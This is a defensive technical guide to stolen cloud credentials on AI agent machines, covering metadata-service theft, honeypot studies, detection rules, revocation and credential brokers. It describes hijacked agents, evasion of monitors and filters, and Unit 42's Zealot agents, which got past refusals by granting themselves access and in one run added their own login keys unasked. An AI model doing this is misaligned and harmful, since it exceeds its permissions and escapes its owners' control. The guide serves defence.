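Temporary credentials normally work from any computer on the internet until they expire, so a thief who copies them from an agent machine can use them at home, as Paige Thompson did with Capital One's in 2019. A thief who still controls the machine when they expire can fetch new ones from the metadata service. The damage depends mainly on what the attached role may do, but also on how long the thief's access lasts and whether the owner has limited where the credentials work.

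### How much can a thief copy before the credentials expire?

Suppose the credentials have five hours left and the thief can copy data at 1 gigabit per second, which is 125 megabytes per second or 450 gigabytes an hour. If the role can read only one 40-gigabyte storage bucket, the thief can copy all of it in 320 seconds. If the role can read 20 terabytes, the thief can copy about 2.25 terabytes before the credentials expire. The table also covers credentials with one hour left and a thief who keeps control of the machine.

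| What the role can read | One hour left | Five hours left | Thief keeps fetching new credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 gigabytes | All, in 320 seconds | All, in 320 seconds | All, in 320 seconds |
| 20 terabytes | 0.45 terabytes | 2.25 terabytes | All, in about 44 hours |

Amazon's credentials last for hours, so their expiry doesn't protect the small bucket, half of which the thief can copy in 160 seconds. Expiry protects almost nine-tenths of the larger store, but only if the thief has lost control of the machine. The thief can also copy the most valuable files first, and a customer list may take up far less space than the backups stored beside it.

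Narrow permissions help more. In five hours, the thief gets 56 times as much data with the broad role as with the narrow one. Slowing down the agent machine's connection would not change these figures if the thief uses the credentials from another machine, because the storage service then sends the data straight to the thief.

Some permissions let a thief make changes that outlast the credentials. AWS's *GuardDuty IAM finding types*, the manual for Amazon's threat-detection service, lists calls that attackers use to keep their access, including one that creates a long-term access key. If the role allows that call, the thief can create a key within seconds. Another listed call makes a storage bucket automatically copy its files to a second bucket, and the copying can continue after the credentials expire.

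### How attackers use stolen access

Attackers already send AI servers programs that collect credentials from metadata services. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) describes a honeypot that imitates AI services but never runs what attackers send it. Over eight weeks between May and July 2026, it recorded 24,192 requests. Three addresses sent 601 of them to an imitation of LiteLLM, software that forwards requests to many companies' models. LiteLLM's feature for testing tools starts whatever program a request specifies, and each of the 601 requests used it to deliver a program for stealing credentials.

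That program first searches files and the settings of running software for keys. Then it queries the metadata service on EC2, using IMDSv2 and falling back to IMDSv1, so requiring a session token would not stop it. It uses the identity it obtained to search several services that store passwords and keys, and returns everything it found in its reply to the original request. A second version arrived three days later and could also query Azure's metadata service.

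Hammouchi and Lenzini point out that a monitor looking for unusual outgoing connections would miss this theft, because the program never opens one. An alarm for credentials used on another computer might miss it too, since the program runs its search on the victim's machine.

The study does not show how often such attacks succeed. The program never ran, and three addresses seen by a single server are too few to estimate how common it is. The attackers connected directly to an exposed service and did not need to hijack an agent. But a hijacked agent that ran the same program could collect the same credentials.

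A second honeypot study, *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (hrbrmstr, 2026), measured how quickly thieves tried AWS keys planted in files on decoy servers. On 29 August a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets of keys, and ten seconds later it was trying them on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. It made 19 calls to the cheapest of Amazon's own Nova models, perhaps to check that the keys worked before selling them. On 3 September a machine in Brussels also tried a key ten seconds after taking it.

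All the model calls failed because the role behind the keys had a policy that denied everything. The keys came from files, not a metadata service, and the ten-second figure is based on two occasions. Still, a thief's software can try credentials just as quickly wherever it found them. hrbrmstr also saw a separate operator make 34 calls in one second. Those calls came from machines in Amazon's cloud, at different addresses from the machines that had taken the keys.

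Automated attackers can also work around missing permissions. Unit 42's *Can AI Attack the Cloud?* describes Zealot, a team of AI agents built to attack a deliberately vulnerable Google Cloud environment. The researchers put Zealot on a virtual machine and told it to steal sensitive data from BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, without telling it how.

Zealot scanned the network and found a web application with an SSRF flaw on a connected network. It used the flaw to get an access token from the metadata service. Google's service requires a header, so either the flaw must have let Zealot add one or the application must have supplied it.

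Zealot used the token to try to open a dataset labelled "production", but Google refused the request. Zealot then created a storage bucket and exported a table into it, but could not read the bucket either. It gave itself a role with access to the bucket and read the data. To know whether the data was safe, the owner would have had to check whether the service account could export data or change permissions, as well as whether it could open the dataset.

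Unit 42 reports that people sometimes had to step in when one of Zealot's agents got stuck in a loop or spent too long on an irrelevant address. The researchers had also planted the weaknesses themselves, so the test shows that AI agents can complete such a chain but doesn't measure how often they would succeed against a real company. In one run, Zealot added its own login keys to a machine without being told to, which would have let it return after its token expired.

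### Tying credentials to their machine

Owners can make stolen EC2 credentials much less useful on other machines. AWS's *IAM Roles for Amazon EC2 now provide Credential Control Properties* (2023) announces two properties that Amazon attaches to all credentials it issues to an EC2 machine. They identify the machine's virtual private cloud (VPC), which is a private network in the owner's account, and its main private IP address. An owner can write a policy that refuses any request whose origin doesn't match these properties.

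The comparison works only if the request goes through a VPC endpoint, a private connection between the owner's network and an Amazon service. If a request arrives over the service's public address, AWS has no VPC or private address to compare, so the policy refuses it even if it came from the right machine. The owner therefore has to set up an endpoint for each service the agent uses, or exempt that service, before turning the policy on.

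AWS's *How to use policies to restrict where EC2 instance credentials can be* includes sample policies with several exceptions:

- **Services without an endpoint.** The owner can exempt calls to a service that has no VPC endpoint. A thief can then make those calls from anywhere, if the role allows them.
- **Amazon services acting for the role.** Athena, which searches stored data, may read files in S3 on the role's behalf. The thief would still have to get the first request, to Athena, past the policy.
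- **Encrypted disks.** Machines need to reach Amazon's encryption-key service when they attach an encrypted disk, so the sample policy allows this.
- **Chosen roles.** The owner can exempt a role by giving it a tag. Anyone who can add that tag can turn off the protection, so the owner should restrict who may do so.

AWS says an owner can check only the VPC, because every VPC has a unique identifier, but another machine in the same VPC could then use the stolen credentials. Checking only the private address is unsafe, because different networks can use the same private addresses. To tie credentials to one machine, an owner has to check both. AWS updated its advice in January 2025 to cover limits on service permissions with VPC endpoints, so owners should not copy a policy from an older version.

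The two properties exist only on credentials issued to EC2 machines, so an owner can't use them to protect a role on AgentCore. Before 2023, owners had to write the permitted networks and addresses into the policy by hand. That method might work for an AgentCore agent, but only if the agent's calls go through the owner's network.

These policies cannot stop a thief who runs code on the agent machine, because the requests come from an allowed location. But they force the thief to keep using that machine. If the owner disconnects it, the thief can use the credentials elsewhere only for calls that the policy exempts. Stolen files must also leave through the owner's network, where the owner may be able to block or notice the transfer.

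### Amazon's alarms for stolen credentials

GuardDuty, Amazon's threat-detection service, has two alerts for stolen EC2 credentials. One fires when somebody uses them from outside AWS, and the other when somebody uses them from a different AWS account. Both have high severity by default, though AWS lowers the second to medium if the other account is linked to the owner's.

The table compares these alerts with a policy that checks both the network and the private address.

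| Where the thief uses EC2 credentials | Policy checking network and address | GuardDuty's stolen-credential alerts |
|---|---|---|
| A computer outside AWS | Refuses, apart from exempted calls | Can alert |
| A machine in another AWS account | Refuses, apart from exempted calls | Can alert |
| Another machine in the owner's account | Refuses, apart from exempted calls | No alert |
| The agent machine itself | Allows | No alert |

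GuardDuty's detection has gaps even in the first two rows. If activity from an outside computer or account continues, GuardDuty's machine-learning model eventually classifies it as normal and GuardDuty stops issuing the alert for that source, so the owner needs to investigate the first alert promptly. When a thief in another account uses a VPC endpoint, GuardDuty can detect this only for services that record network activity at their endpoints.

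Legitimate calls can also trigger alerts. Some companies send their cloud machines' traffic through an office gateway, which makes the calls seem to come from outside AWS. AWS suggests a rule that suppresses alerts for the gateway's address, but this would also suppress alerts about a thief who could send traffic through the same gateway.

GuardDuty has similar alerts for ECS container tasks and for Lambda credentials used outside AWS. Its list of alerts includes none for AgentCore credentials. Some of its more general alerts could still catch a thief, such as those for unusual attempts to read stored secrets or for calls made through the Tor network to list an account's resources. Thompson listed Capital One's buckets through Tor, but a thief could avoid that alert by using another connection.

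Amazon also offers an optional plan for AI services. According to AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection*, it collects activity logs from Bedrock, AgentCore and SageMaker, Amazon's service for building and running models. But the three alerts in AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection finding types* are about the use of models:

- An identity calls a model in an unusual way, for example from a new address.
- An identity sends or receives an unusually large amount of text, which can run up the owner's bill.
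- A Bedrock filter detects a direct prompt injection with high confidence.

The first alert could help against thieves like those who took the planted keys, because those thieves went straight to a Bedrock model. The third requires the owner to set up the filter and covers direct injection, in which the attacker writes the prompt. Its description does not mention detecting instructions hidden in a web page that the agent reads. None of the three alerts reports that a program has read credentials from the metadata service. All three have low severity by default, so an owner who looks only at serious alerts may miss them.

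### Alarms for the request itself

Google Cloud has an alert that can fire earlier, when an AI agent tries to fetch a service account token from the metadata server. It could therefore catch the theft even if the thief's code uses the token only inside the agent's own environment.

The alert is for agents hosted on Google's agent platform, which appear in it as "ReasoningEngine" resources, so it may not cover agent software running on an ordinary virtual machine. Its default severity is low, and Google Cloud tells owners to look for related alerts, because the request may reflect poor practice rather than an attack. Legitimate software also fetches tokens from this server, so the request alone is weak evidence of an attack.

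The owner of an EC2 machine can install software that watches for suspicious commands. Datadog Security Labs' *Stealing EC2 instance credentials through the Instance Metadata Service* recommends looking for commands that query the metadata address directly. This can catch an agent that uses a common command-line tool, but a program that makes the request in its own code may not produce such a command. An agent with administrator rights might also be able to turn the monitor off.

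Elastic, a company that sells search and security software, has a detection rule called *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Runtime Prompt Targeting Credentials or Instance Metadata*, which searches the logged prompts sent to AgentCore agents for attempts to obtain credentials. It matches metadata addresses and paths, the names of AWS keys, and common prompt-injection phrases when they appear with words such as "password" or "exfiltrate". The rule runs every ten minutes and raises an alert even if the model refused the request.

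The rule checks only the prompt that a caller sent to the agent, so it misses hostile text that the agent finds in a web page, a file or a tool's reply. It also matches only particular wording, so a request phrased differently might not trigger it. It can produce false alarms too, for example when a customer asks an innocent question about the metadata service. Owners can use it to find people probing a public chatbot, but the absence of an alert is very weak evidence that no prompt injection came from the web.

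### What the activity logs leave out

CloudTrail, Amazon's activity log, records calls to Amazon's services but not a program's requests to the metadata service. The first sign of a theft in CloudTrail is therefore usually a call the thief makes with the credentials.

That call appears under the name of the attached role, which the agent and its tools also use, so an investigator has to check other details, such as the source address or the software that sent the request. If the thief's program runs on the agent's machine, its source address will match the agent's, and it may use the same Amazon library.

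Elastic's rule *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Execution Role Used Outside Its Runtime* (2026) instead detects a change in behaviour. It raises an alert when an AgentCore role successfully calls an Amazon service that it has not called in the past seven days. For instance, an agent that normally uses only Bedrock would trigger the rule by listing EC2 machines. Despite its name, the rule can reveal a thief working inside the agent's microVM as well as one working outside it.

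The rule excludes Bedrock, AgentCore, Amazon's container registry and its main logging services, because agents use them routinely. Much of the AgentCorruption attack consisted of calls to these services, including the calls that read other agents' memories and downloaded their images. The rule could have detected the researchers retrieving stored secrets, but not those earlier steps. It also misses theft from any other service that the agent regularly uses. If an agent reads customer files from S3 as part of its job, a thief can copy the same files without triggering an alert.

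Elastic's rule matches roles whose names start with "AgentCore-" or contain "BedrockAgentCore". Many owners name roles after projects instead, and the rule won't cover those roles unless the owner changes it.

CloudTrail does not record some of the most important AgentCore calls unless the owner turns on data events, which cost extra. Mitigant found that the missing calls include those that read or write an agent's memory, run code in an interpreter or call another agent. Mitigant's test attack took less than a minute, so an owner who turns on data events only after suspecting a theft will probably be too late to record it.

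When Mitigant planted a false instruction in an agent's memory, CloudTrail's data events recorded the write but hid the text. The owner would have to inspect the memory to find out what the thief had written. Ordinary reads and writes also greatly outnumbered the malicious ones, so the owner would need detection rules to spot the attack.

Planted keys are an easy addition to these alarms. An owner can put a set of AWS keys in a file on the agent machine, give them a role that denies everything, and set an alert for any attempt to use them. Legitimate software has no reason to use these keys, so an alert probably means a real intrusion. The program that the InferD honeypot captured searched files for keys before it queried the metadata service, so it might have found such a decoy, but a thief who goes straight to the metadata service would not.

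### Cancelling credentials that a thief already has

Stopping the machine or detaching its role does not cancel credentials that AWS has already issued, so the thief's copy can still work until it expires. To stop it sooner, the owner can revoke the role's active sessions. AWS then adds a policy to the role that denies every request signed with credentials issued before the revocation.

The owner should isolate the machine before revoking its credentials. Revocation does not affect credentials that Amazon issues later, so a thief who still has code on the machine can wait for the metadata service to provide a new set. On Google Cloud and Azure, the owner can remove permissions from the stolen identity, but this also affects every other program that uses it.

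Revocation on AWS has a similar side effect. If 50 machines share a role, all 50 lose access until they receive new credentials, which gives owners a reason to hesitate. Datadog Security Labs lists the lost productivity among the consequences of an attack. When GuardDuty alerts owners to outside use, AWS tells them to check whether they recognise the external address, which is sensible but takes time.

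The 40-gigabyte example shows how little time defenders may have to respond. Elastic's role rule runs every five minutes. At 1 gigabit per second, a thief can copy 37.5 gigabytes between runs, before anybody has read an alert. Automatic revocation would be faster, but a false alarm could then interrupt every machine with that role. Giving each agent its own role makes this risk much easier to accept, because a false alarm would interrupt only one agent.

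After revoking the sessions, the owner still has to find out what the thief did. Elastic advises replacing any secrets the role could reach and reviewing everything the role did from the first suspicious call onwards. The review should cover new access keys, changed permissions, rules that copy data from storage buckets, and entries in agents' memories. Any long-term key the thief created belongs to a different identity, so revoking the role's sessions does not cancel it.

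## Can the machine be cut off from the metadata service?

An owner can cut an agent off from the metadata service, which stops even code that could complete the session-token exchange. On EC2, the surest way is to turn the service off for the whole machine with a cloud setting. If other software needs the service, the owner can block only the agent. The options differ mainly in whether the agent's own code can undo them.

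| Where the owner blocks access | What loses access | Can agent code with administrator rights undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud setting (EC2) | Everything on the machine | Only with cloud credentials that allow it to change the setting |
| Firewall inside the machine, for all programs | Everything on the machine | Yes |
| Firewall inside the machine, for the agent's user | Programs that run as that user | Yes |
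| Network rule on the agent's container | Everything in the container | Not if the container lacks the right to change network rules |
| Filter on the host, outside the agent's virtual machine | Everything in the virtual machine | Not without breaking out of the virtual machine |
| Ordinary cloud firewall (EC2) | Nothing | There is no block to undo |

### Turning the service off

Amazon added the option to turn off the metadata service in November 2019, along with IMDSv2, according to AWS's *Announcing Updates to Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service* (2019). When the service is off, no code on the machine can read the metadata, whatever its privileges.

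The owner can turn the service off on a running machine and back on at any time, according to AWS's *Modify instance metadata options for existing instances*. The owner should therefore restrict who can change the setting. AWS suggests a policy that allows only one chosen role to change it, and that role should not be the one attached to the agent machine.

Owners can also turn the service off when they launch the machine or in the account's default settings for a region. They can't turn it off through the machine image, because AWS lets an image set only the token requirement and the hop limit.

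This setting exists for EC2 machines. None of AgentCore's network modes turns off MMDS.

### What stops working

AWS warns that turning off the service will break software that relies on the metadata, and advises careful testing first. The most obvious problems occur at start-up. Many Linux images use a program called cloud-init to set up a new machine. Cloud-init's *Amazon EC2* says that the program uses the metadata by default to configure additional network interfaces and addresses. The owner's start-up script usually arrives through the service too, so a machine that starts with the service off never receives it.

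A machine normally needs to configure its network, install software and download its settings only once. The owner can leave the metadata service on for these jobs, then turn it off before the agent starts. Gruntwork, a company that publishes ready-made infrastructure code, offers a script that a machine can run at the end of its start-up to turn the service off.

The script works only if the machine's attached role has permission to change the metadata settings. That permission also allows anyone with the role's credentials to turn the service back on. It is safer to change the settings from a program outside the machine, such as the one that launches it.

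Credential renewal continues for as long as the machine runs, so it cannot be finished before the agent starts. Suppose a program has credentials that expire at 15:00 and the owner turns the metadata service off at 09:30. The program's calls to Amazon's services will work normally until 15:00 and then fail, so a ten-minute test would not reveal the problem.

During those remaining hours, agent code with administrator rights may be able to read the credentials from the memory of the program that fetched them. An owner who uses a role only for start-up should therefore give it very few permissions.

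Management software can fail in the same way, including Systems Manager when it uses the instance identity role. Losing management software matters less on a short-lived agent machine that the owner would replace rather than repair.

Going back to a long-term key on the disk would be worse, because a hijacked agent could read that too.

### Why an ordinary cloud firewall does not help

Security groups do not filter traffic to instance metadata or ECS task metadata, according to AWS. A security group is a firewall that Amazon runs outside the machine, and customers normally use it to control the machine's traffic. Network access control lists, which filter traffic entering and leaving part of a network, do not filter metadata traffic either. AWS's *Control subnet traffic with network access control lists* tells owners to use the EC2 metadata settings instead.

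The owner's firewall rules don't apply to metadata requests because those requests never enter the owner's cloud network. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance IP addressing*, a machine that contacts a link-local service communicates with the physical host it runs on. AWS re:Post's *How Amazon VPC Lattice Routes Traffic at the Data Plane Level* explains that on modern EC2 machines, a hardware card in the host intercepts the request and replies.

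One AWS page, *How do I troubleshoot instance metadata issues on my EC2 Linux instance?*, lists security groups among the possible causes of a refused request, which conflicts with the networking guides. The guides are more convincing because they state explicitly that security groups don't filter metadata requests, and this limit follows from the way the service works.

Security groups also do not filter lookups sent to Amazon's own DNS servers. Even if an owner uses a security group to block all outgoing traffic, a hijacked agent may still be able to fetch credentials and send them out through DNS lookups, as BeyondTrust did from AgentCore's sandbox. Amazon sells a separate DNS firewall that filters these lookups.

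### A firewall inside the machine

A firewall in the machine's own operating system can block requests to the metadata service. AWS's *Limit access to the Instance Metadata Service* describes rules that block every program, one user's programs, or all programs except a trusted user's. Rules for particular users let the owner's monitoring software keep renewing its credentials while blocking an agent that runs as a different user.

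AWS prefers a rule that names the users allowed to reach the metadata service. If the owner later installs a program that runs under another user, that program has no access until somebody grants it. A rule that blocks only the agent's user would give the program access by default.

These rules are easy to get slightly wrong:

- On Linux, rules made with the common iptables tool disappear when the machine restarts, unless the owner arranges to save them.
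- The service has a separate IPv6 address, if the owner has enabled it, and this needs its own rule.
- A rule that blocks every address beginning with 169.254 also blocks Amazon's link-local addresses for name lookups and clock synchronisation.

More seriously, an administrator can delete the firewall rule. AWS's troubleshooting page gives the command for owners who have blocked the service by mistake. An agent with administrator rights, such as Cursor's, can run that command or make its metadata request as the trusted user. A firewall inside the machine is therefore useful only if the agent runs as an ordinary user and has no way to become an administrator.

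### Sandman's container rule

A container rule can hold even when the agent is an administrator inside the container. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that Amazon uses to train coding agents. Each agent runs commands and edits files in a container called a sandbox, where code runs as root, the Linux administrator account. In two weeks of October 2026, the service created 3.13 million sandboxes for 122 training runs.

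Linux divides root's powers into capabilities, and a program needs the NET_ADMIN capability to change network rules. Before the agent's container starts, two short-lived setup containers with this capability install rules on the network connection they share with it. The agent's container cannot change those rules.

The "outbound guard" allows only traffic within the sandbox and replies to incoming connections, so it blocks requests to the metadata service. A second guard limits what can connect to the sandbox. Sandman's developers had found that an unrelated container could run commands in sandboxes whose outgoing traffic was blocked.

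The outbound guard was necessary because the machines had a hop limit of 2. Sandboxes without the guard could obtain session tokens, but the developers deliberately did not check whether they could also get credentials. Two of the four training campaigns ran without the guard, in roughly 290,000 sandboxes. Yan and colleagues report that other unguarded workloads on the same machines are still exposed.

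When one program created sandboxes one at a time, the median creation time was 2.2 seconds without the guards and 3.7 seconds with both. The test did not measure the guards separately, so blocking the metadata service alone may add less than 1.5 seconds. In a burst of 10,000 requests, the last sandbox was usable after 315 seconds with both guards, compared with 237 to 282 seconds in three runs without them. These delays are small for an agent that will work for many minutes, but more noticeable for one that needs a new sandbox for every short command.

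The developers found a more serious problem in a separate check, when they tested six sandboxes labeled as blocking outgoing traffic and all six could reach the internet. The label itself blocked nothing. Only a modified version of the program that creates sandboxes installed the guard that blocks traffic, and these six had the label but not the guard.

The other 2,540 sandboxes with that label did have the guard, so the fault affected only the test sandboxes, but nobody could have told the two groups apart by their labels. The developers changed the program so that it applies the label only if it also installs the rules, and tests of connections and name lookups then passed. Sandman also now runs a probe inside each sandbox used for grading, to compare its actual network access with what the job specified.

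The container still shares an operating-system kernel with other containers on the machine, and Yan and colleagues do not claim that it would withstand an attack from a malicious one. If an agent breaks out of its container, as Reco's researchers did on Cursor's machine, the container's rule no longer applies to it.

Blocking all outgoing traffic also suits Sandman better than it would most agents, because the software that calls the model runs outside the sandbox and the sandbox needs little network access. Even so, when the developers tested 500 known solutions to coding tasks, 11 gave different results with outgoing traffic blocked.

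### Tracekit Box's filter on the host

An agent that needs the internet requires a more selective filter. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source system that runs each agent job in a microVM with no network card. The microVM can reach only its host, where a proxy decides which connections to make. Ghosh put the controls on the host because code with administrator rights inside the microVM could stop or deceive any monitor running beside it.

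The owner gives the proxy a list of approved sites. A simple filter might check only whether a requested name is on the list, but whoever controls that name can make it point to the metadata address. Tracekit Box handles a request for an approved name in three steps:

1. The proxy looks up the name on the host, so the microVM makes no lookups of its own.
2. It refuses the connection if the result is a metadata address, another link-local address, a private address or one of the host's own addresses. The owner's list cannot override this.
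3. It connects to the address it has just checked, without looking up the name again.

Without the third step, a second lookup could return a different address and leave a gap like the one in MLflow. The proxy also recognises IPv4 addresses written inside IPv6 ones. Rewording a program helped an attacker get past AgentCore's text filter, but it does not help here because the proxy checks the destination.

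If a name is not on the list, the proxy waits up to two minutes for a person to approve it. It does not look up the name before approval, because the lookup itself could carry stolen data to an attacker's DNS server.

In a test on 26 October 2026, a program inside the microVM tried to reach 169.254.169.254 and the proxy refused the request. This was one of 13 checks of the whole system, all of which passed. Automated tests with unusual inputs found two gaps in the rules for blocking addresses, and Ghosh fixed both.

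These were scripted tests, and Ghosh says nobody has yet put a capable agent in the system and told it to get out. Tracekit Box is a first release and does not yet use Firecracker's "jailer", an extra layer of confinement around the microVM. According to Yan and colleagues, running Firecracker on EC2 requires either a whole physical server or a machine that supports running virtual machines inside it.

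### Testing the block from inside

Sandman's mislabelled sandboxes are a good reason to test a block rather than rely on a setting or label. The operator should send a request to the metadata service from the container where the agent's commands run, as the same user, because a test from an administrator's login elsewhere on the machine may give a different result.

The test request should follow the cloud's documented procedure. On EC2, the operator should first ask for an IMDSv2 session token, and on Google Cloud or Azure, the request should include the required header. The service may reject an incomplete request even though nothing blocks the route, and the operator may mistake the rejection for a working block. The operator can ask for something harmless, such as the machine's name, so that no credentials end up in a log.

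AWS's troubleshooting page helps to interpret the result on EC2:

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Connection refused | A firewall inside the machine blocked the request |
| Error 403 | The service is off, a proxy refused the request, or the request used IMDSv1 where IMDSv2 is required |
| Error 401 | The service is reachable, but the request had no valid session token |
| No reply | Unclear: a firewall, a proxy fault or the hop limit could be responsible |
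| A session token or metadata | The service is reachable and the block has failed |

A 403 from a proxy is reassuring only if the agent's code has no other route to the metadata service. Programs can often ignore a machine's proxy settings and connect directly, so the operator should repeat the test without the proxy. In Tracekit Box, a direct request fails because the microVM has no connection except through the proxy.

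The operator should also test the IPv6 address if it is enabled and, on ECS, the separate address that serves task metadata. If the block is a firewall rule, the operator should try to remove it with the agent's rights, since a hijacked agent could do the same. The tests are worth repeating after a restart or a change to the machine image, and whenever a new sandbox starts, before the agent reads anything from outside.

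## Can an agent machine work without cloud credentials?

An agent machine can do many jobs without cloud credentials. If the owner attaches no role to the machine, the metadata service has no credentials for the owner's storage or databases, so a hijacked agent cannot get them there, whatever code it runs. But the agent usually has to save files and call a model, and those calls need credentials somewhere. The owner can keep them outside the machine, in a service that makes approved calls for the agent. A hijacked agent may misuse that service, but it cannot copy the credentials.

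### No role, an empty role and a narrow role

Owners sometimes call a machine credential-free when it has a role with few or no permissions. The table for EC2 shows how the difference matters to a thief.

| Arrangement | What the metadata service returns | What a thief can do |
|---|---|---|
| No attached role | No role credentials; the instance identity credentials are still there | Identify the account and the machine |
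| Role with no permissions | Valid credentials under the role's name | Identify the account and the role; use anything whose own policy admits the role |
| Role with narrow permissions | Valid credentials under the role's name | All of the above, plus whatever the role allows |

An administrator can check a machine's metadata for signs of an instance profile, the container that connects a role to a machine. According to AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM and Amazon EC2*, a missing "iam" section suggests that the machine has no instance profile.

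A thief can identify the account in all three cases by calling Amazon's GetCallerIdentity, which returns the identity that the credentials belong to. AWS lists it among the few calls that accept instance identity credentials. Vollmer (2026), in *AWS Serverless Infrastructure from WebAssembly Components*, points out that the call needs no permissions and that a role's policy cannot forbid it. The account number alone does not give the thief access to anything.

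A role with no permissions is less safe than it looks. If a storage bucket in the same account has an access policy that names the role, the role can use the bucket. An administrator may also add permissions to the role later, perhaps for another machine that shares it. An owner who must attach a role but wants it to do nothing should give it a policy that explicitly denies everything, which overrides any permission a bucket grants.

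The simplest option is to launch the machine without a role. If the machine is already running, the owner should detach the instance profile rather than just remove the role from it, because AWS warns that removing the role may not take effect for up to an hour.

### Machines that get an identity anyway

Systems Manager can still give a management role to a machine launched without one if an administrator has turned on Default Host Management Configuration. According to AWS's *Configure instance permissions required for Systems Manager*, the setting covers every EC2 machine in the account and region that uses IMDSv2 and has a recent version of Amazon's management program installed.

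An owner who looks only for an instance profile will miss this role, because the feature works without one. A hijacked agent with administrator rights could probably get the role's credentials, since it can do anything on the machine that the management program can do.

The default management role has only the permissions that Systems Manager needs. But if an administrator adds a permission, AWS applies it to every managed machine in the account and region, including any that run agents. The owner can avoid this by running agents in an account where the setting is off, or by leaving the management program out of the agents' machine image.

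Google Cloud provides two command options, `--no-service-account` and `--no-scopes`, for creating a machine without its default service account. Google Cloud's *gcloud compute instances set-service-account* describes how to remove the account from an existing machine with `--no-service-account`. A service account with no roles is Google's version of the empty role. The metadata server still returns a token, but the token gives no access to resources.

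AgentCore Runtime always requires a role, but Browser Use, a company that sells web agents, advertises microVMs with "zero credentials" on AgentCore. Cundric explains in *How We Built Secure, Scalable Agent Infrastructure with AWS Bedrock AgentCore* that each microVM has a role that can only download its own container image and write logs. This is far better than AgentCore's old defaults, but a program in the microVM can still steal the role's credentials, and an attacker could use them to fill the logs with false entries.

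### What operators use the role for

Operators usually attach a role for one of four reasons, and each has a substitute.

| Reason for the role | Substitute | What a thief could copy from the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Saving files and screen recordings | An upload link for each file | The link, which soon expires |
| Sending logs | A collector outside the machine | Nothing |
| Remote management | Replacing the machine instead of repairing it | Nothing |
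| Calling a model | A credential broker that adds the key | A token that only the broker accepts |

A machine that sends its own logs to Amazon's log service needs permission to write them, which AWS suggests limiting to a single log stream. If a collector outside the machine records the logs instead, the machine doesn't need that permission. The collector can record the orchestrator's commands, their output and the machine's outgoing connections. It cannot record what a program does inside the machine without producing output or connections. An owner who wants that detail still needs monitoring software on the machine, and a hijacked agent with administrator rights could interfere with that software.

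Systems Manager lets administrators log in to a machine, check it for missing security patches and keep an inventory of its software. These features are useful on a server that runs for years. Browser Use's AgentCore sessions last eight hours at most, so the company can patch the next image and let the old machines shut down.

### Upload links

An upload link, which Amazon calls a presigned URL, lets a program without cloud credentials save one file. A service outside the agent machine uses its own credentials to sign a web address that specifies the file's name, the action (here, an upload) and an expiry time. The agent's software then sends the file to that address with an ordinary web request, and the storage service checks the signature.

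AWS's *Download and upload objects with presigned URLs* describes these links as bearer tokens, so anyone who has one can use it. A link can do no more than the identity that signed it. A bucket policy can impose a maximum age on all links, in case a programmer accidentally creates one that lasts for days. AWS's example rejects links more than ten minutes old, and another in AWS's *Additional guardrails* allows fifteen. A link signed with temporary credentials stops working when they expire, according to a discussion on AWS re:Post.

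An upload through a presigned URL replaces any existing file with the same name, according to AWS's *Uploading objects with presigned URLs*, so whoever creates the link should choose the name carefully.

An owner could instead give the machine temporary credentials that work for one file and one action. AWS's *Overview of presigned URLs* says this is possible, but that Amazon limits how fast a customer can request these credentials, which becomes a problem at large scale.

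### Credential brokers

*How We Built Secure, Scalable Agent Sandbox Infrastructure* (Cundric, 2026) describes two ways to protect credentials through isolation. In the first, the agent software runs on the company's own servers and sends only risky work, such as running code, to an isolated machine that holds no secrets. In the second, the whole agent runs on the isolated machine and reaches other services through a credential broker, which is a service outside that machine that holds the real credentials and makes approved calls for the agent.

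Browser Use started with the first and moved to the second because its agents shared a server with its customer-facing software. Restarting that server killed every running agent, and an agent that used too much memory slowed the service for customers.

A model call now works like this:

1. When a job starts, the machine receives the broker's address and a token for that job. (This job token is Browser Use's own and has nothing to do with IMDSv2's session token.)
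2. The agent's software sends its model request to the broker, with the job token attached.
3. The broker checks that the job is still active, replaces the token with the real key and forwards the request to the model's provider.
4. The broker passes the reply back without the key. It also counts usage and enforces a spending limit.

For files, the broker supplies upload and download links that are valid only for that job's files.

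Cundric considers the job token useless elsewhere, because the machine sits in a private network and can reach only the broker. The later AgentCore version is less strict. Cundric still describes the broker as the agent's only way to reach anything outside, but the same post lists public web connections among those the network allows. A hijacked agent there could send a customer's data, or an unexpired upload link, to a website the attacker chooses.

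Other companies have adopted similar designs. Anthropic keeps the access tokens for its agents' custom tools in a vault, and a proxy fetches the right one when Claude calls a tool. Anthropic considered relying on tokens with narrow permissions, but this would have assumed that Claude could not find a harmful use for a limited token, which is less safe to assume as Claude becomes more capable. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* mentions a variant from the hosting company Vercel, whose firewall adds credentials to requests as they leave the agent's machine.

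The simplest alternative is to put a token on the agent's machine. Cloudflare, which sells network and hosting services, calls this the least secure method because the owner has to trust that the machine will never leak the token.

### Saving one report in three ways

Suppose an agent has to save sales report 1042 in a bucket that holds the 1,041 earlier reports. It has read a hostile web page and now follows an attacker's instructions.

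If the machine has a role with AWS's sample policy for AgentCore, the role can read and write any file in one bucket. The agent's software gets temporary credentials from the metadata service and uses them to upload the report. The attacker's code gets the same credentials and can use them to read or overwrite all the earlier reports. It can do this from any computer unless the owner has limited where the credentials work. The policy doesn't let the role list the bucket, so the attacker has to know the files' names, but the names of numbered reports are easy to guess.

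A machine with no cloud role can still upload files if a service outside it signs an upload link. For example, the service signs a link for report 1042 that lasts ten minutes, and the agent's software uses it to upload the file. An attacker who hijacks the agent can use the link to save a false report and replace it until the link expires, but cannot read or change the other reports. This holds only if the service chooses the file's name. If it signs a link for any name the agent requests, the attacker can request a link for report 7 and overwrite that report.

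**With a broker**, the agent's software sends the file to the broker, which saves it under a name the broker chooses. The broker can reject a second upload, an enormous file or one in the wrong format. The attacker can save one false report but gets no link to use elsewhere. The drawback is that the whole file has to pass through the broker, while an upload link lets the software send it straight to storage. That hardly matters for a report, but it could for hours of screen recordings.

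| What the attacker can do | Role | Upload link | Broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read earlier reports | All 1,041 | None | None |
| Overwrite earlier reports | All 1,041 | None | None |
| Save a false report 1042 | Yes | Yes, repeatedly for ten minutes | Yes, once |
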